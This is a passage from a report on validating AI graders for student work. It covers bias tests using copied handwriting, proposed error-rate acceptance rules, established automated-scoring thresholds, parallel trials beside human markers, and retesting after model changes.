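In a large course, the best use of a limited marking budget is to sample one solution from each student, covering as many problems as possible.

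### Handwriting and language background

A grader can be accurate on average and still make most of its errors on one group's work. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that if human markers receive work at random, differences between two markers can be related to students' characteristics only by chance. Differences between a person and a program may be systematic, even if they are no larger than those between two people.

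The cleanest way to test whether handwriting affects marks is to have several people copy the same 50 solutions by hand. Every copy of a solution contains the same mathematics, so it should get the same mark. Marks can also vary from run to run, so the teacher should have the model grade each copy more than once and check whether marks differ more between copies of the same solution than between runs on the same copy. The copies should include conventions that students may have learned in other countries, such as a crossed 7 or a comma for the decimal point.

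For written explanations, the teacher can rephrase an answer in the simpler or less regular English of someone still learning the language. A person needs to confirm that the new version still deserves the same mark. Deng and colleagues used software to alter short science answers. They found that paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, typing errors reduced it, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it most. But some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the grader may have been right to reject those answers.

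Comparing groups of real students is also worthwhile. Among solutions with the same human reference mark, the grader's average mark should not depend on the student's language background. But this comparison needs far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 6%, a teacher would need about 370 independent solutions from each group. The human marks may also be biased. Nagl cites evidence that human graders give higher marks to legible writing. Comparing copied solutions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a human mark.

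### Proposed acceptance rules

There is no accepted error rate for homework graders. The rules in the table are proposals based on the earlier ranking of uses by harm, and a department could reasonably choose other limits.

| Use | Proposed limit on the true error rate | Result that would pass | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Below 10% for false acceptances and for reports with a false statement | At most 4 errors in 100 cases | Let students see the reference solution and report mistakes |
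| Homework that carries credit | Below 5% for false acceptances, false rejections and reports with a false statement | At most 4 errors in 200 cases | Check referred work, a random sample and every complaint |
| Examinations | Below 1% for wrong pass-or-fail results from the whole process, including the human marking | No errors in 300 cases | Mark every script before seeing the grader's mark |

The passing results follow from the same reasoning as the calculation for 300 cases. If the true error rate were at the limit, a passing result would occur less than 5% of the time. Each type of error needs its own cases, so the rule for credit-bearing homework requires 200 faulty solutions and 200 correct ones.

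The limit for practice feedback can be as high as 10% because the alternative in many courses is no feedback, and the reference solution gives students a chance to notice a mistake. At that limit, a student who does ten problems would get one misleading report on average. A grader that passes will usually do better, since it can make errors in no more than 4% of the test cases. A stricter limit would make sense if the course already provides good human feedback.

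Two errors in 87 reports would be within the limit for practice feedback but not the limit for credit-bearing homework. The GPT-4o result still would not qualify for either use, because the researchers did not test the new prompts on separate material.

For homework that carries credit, the grader should also do no worse than the teaching assistant on the same solutions. Two further checks seem sensible for any use. If the grader repeatedly fails on one problem, a person should mark that problem even if the grader's average across problems is good. If the grader rejects a valid method that several students use, it should not be used until someone has fixed the error and tested the correction on new solutions.

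A good grader will sometimes fail these tests. One with a true error rate of 2% has more than a one-in-three chance of making more than four errors in 200 cases. A larger test would reduce that risk but take more marking time.

### Tests for legal examinations

Nagl's October 2026 proposals for grading law examinations have much in common with this plan. They include answers with known outcomes, alternative solutions, errors carried forward, repeated runs, and marks from people who have not seen the model's. They also require recalibration whenever the model changes.

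Nagl adds a safeguard that homework graders could adopt. The model must quote the passage that earns each point, and ordinary software checks that the quotation appears in the student's answer. If it doesn't, the system treats this as a system error and never deducts marks for it. With handwritten work, though, the software can check only the transcription, so a quotation may match text that the student did not write.

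The proposals set no numerical pass mark. They require an examiner to read every script, partly because German law makes the examiner personally responsible for the evaluation. Nagl considers the evidence strongest for feedback on practice work and finds no study that validates grading law examinations for credit without an examiner. The full set of safeguards is untested, although each has some support from law or research.

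### Established standards for automated scoring

Testing companies have used automated scoring for much longer, and they do have numerical thresholds. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three that come from a 2012 paper by Williamson and colleagues:

- The quadratic weighted kappa or correlation between automatic and human scores should be at least 0.70.
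- The kappa should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers.
- The average automatic and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The earlier example of five students shows why one threshold is not enough. That grader's kappa of 0.72 would pass the first requirement, but its average was a full point too low, more than 0.6 standard deviations, so it would fail the third.

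Even all three measures may be insufficient. Casabianca and colleagues studied another, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It estimates how much closer the automatic scores come to the average of all possible human marks than they would if every student were given the average score. A perfect predictor gets 1. One test question had a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average scores, but got only 0.25 on this measure. They note that the measure has no widely accepted threshold and that estimating it requires at least some work with two human marks.

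These thresholds all apply to scores, not feedback, so they can supplement the proposed rules but not replace them. *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice* (Rotou and Rupp, 2020) also bases the decision on factors besides statistics, including the purpose of the scoring, the design of the test and the quality of the human scores.

The older standards also assume that a program gives identical answers identical scores until someone changes it. Most language models can score the same answer differently from one run to the next, so the test should include repeated runs. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) have proposed separate practices for collecting evidence when generative AI does the scoring.

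### A trial run beside human marking

A grader that does well on old homework may still fail in a live course, where students write outside the answer box or upload blurred photographs. Before relying on it, the teacher should run it alongside human markers for several weeks. The human marks should remain official, and the markers should not see the grader's output until they have finished.

The Irvine project came close to this. Over three terms, the software graded 20 quizzes alongside the teaching assistants. The stakes were fairly low because the quizzes counted for about 10% of the course grade. Students in one of the courses received the AI's marks and feedback by email and could answer a survey about them. Of the 301 students who responded, about 60% considered the feedback mostly or very accurate. The independent reviewers rated about 80% of the evaluations fully correct. The two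 figures measure different things, and students may judge feedback more harshly when the AI's mark is lower than the teaching assistant's. A survey can reveal problems that the teacher hadn't thought to test, but it can't replace checking the reports.

The trial also shows how easily an evaluation can leave out difficult work. Yu and colleagues excluded quizzes that their software could not process, for example because of poor scans or writing outside the boxes, and one assistant's entire section, where the scanner had added stray lines to the pages. They report that the exclusions did not depend on the marks, so the accuracy figures are fair for the work the software could process. But in normal use, those students would still need a mark. A course should count every such case as work for a person when calculating how much time automated grading saves.

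### Testing again after a change

A new model version can change how strictly the grader marks, even if the prompt stays the same. Course staff should record the exact version they tested and, where possible, keep using it until the end of term. They should test the grader again after any change to the model, prompt, rubric or transcription software. For each new problem, the teacher should at least check the first 20 or 30 reports before students see them.

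Running the old and new versions on the same solutions makes the comparison more precise. The teacher should check individual errors as well as totals. If the old version misjudges 6 of 300 solutions and the new one misjudges 5 different ones, the total has barely changed, but the update has corrected 6 verdicts and introduced 5 new errors. Every retest should include some new solutions, because repeated adjustments will gradually fit the prompt to the old ones.

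Some problems will appear even if nobody deliberately changes anything, so a person should keep marking a random sample during the term. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* reports that American state testing programmes usually score 10% to 20% of answers twice. In the class of 200, a 10% check would cover 200 of the 2,000 reports. The checker would expect about 5 wrong reports at an error rate of 2.3% and about 16 at 8%, so a serious decline would probably show up within one term. Checking some reports every week would reveal it sooner, while there was still time to correct the marks.
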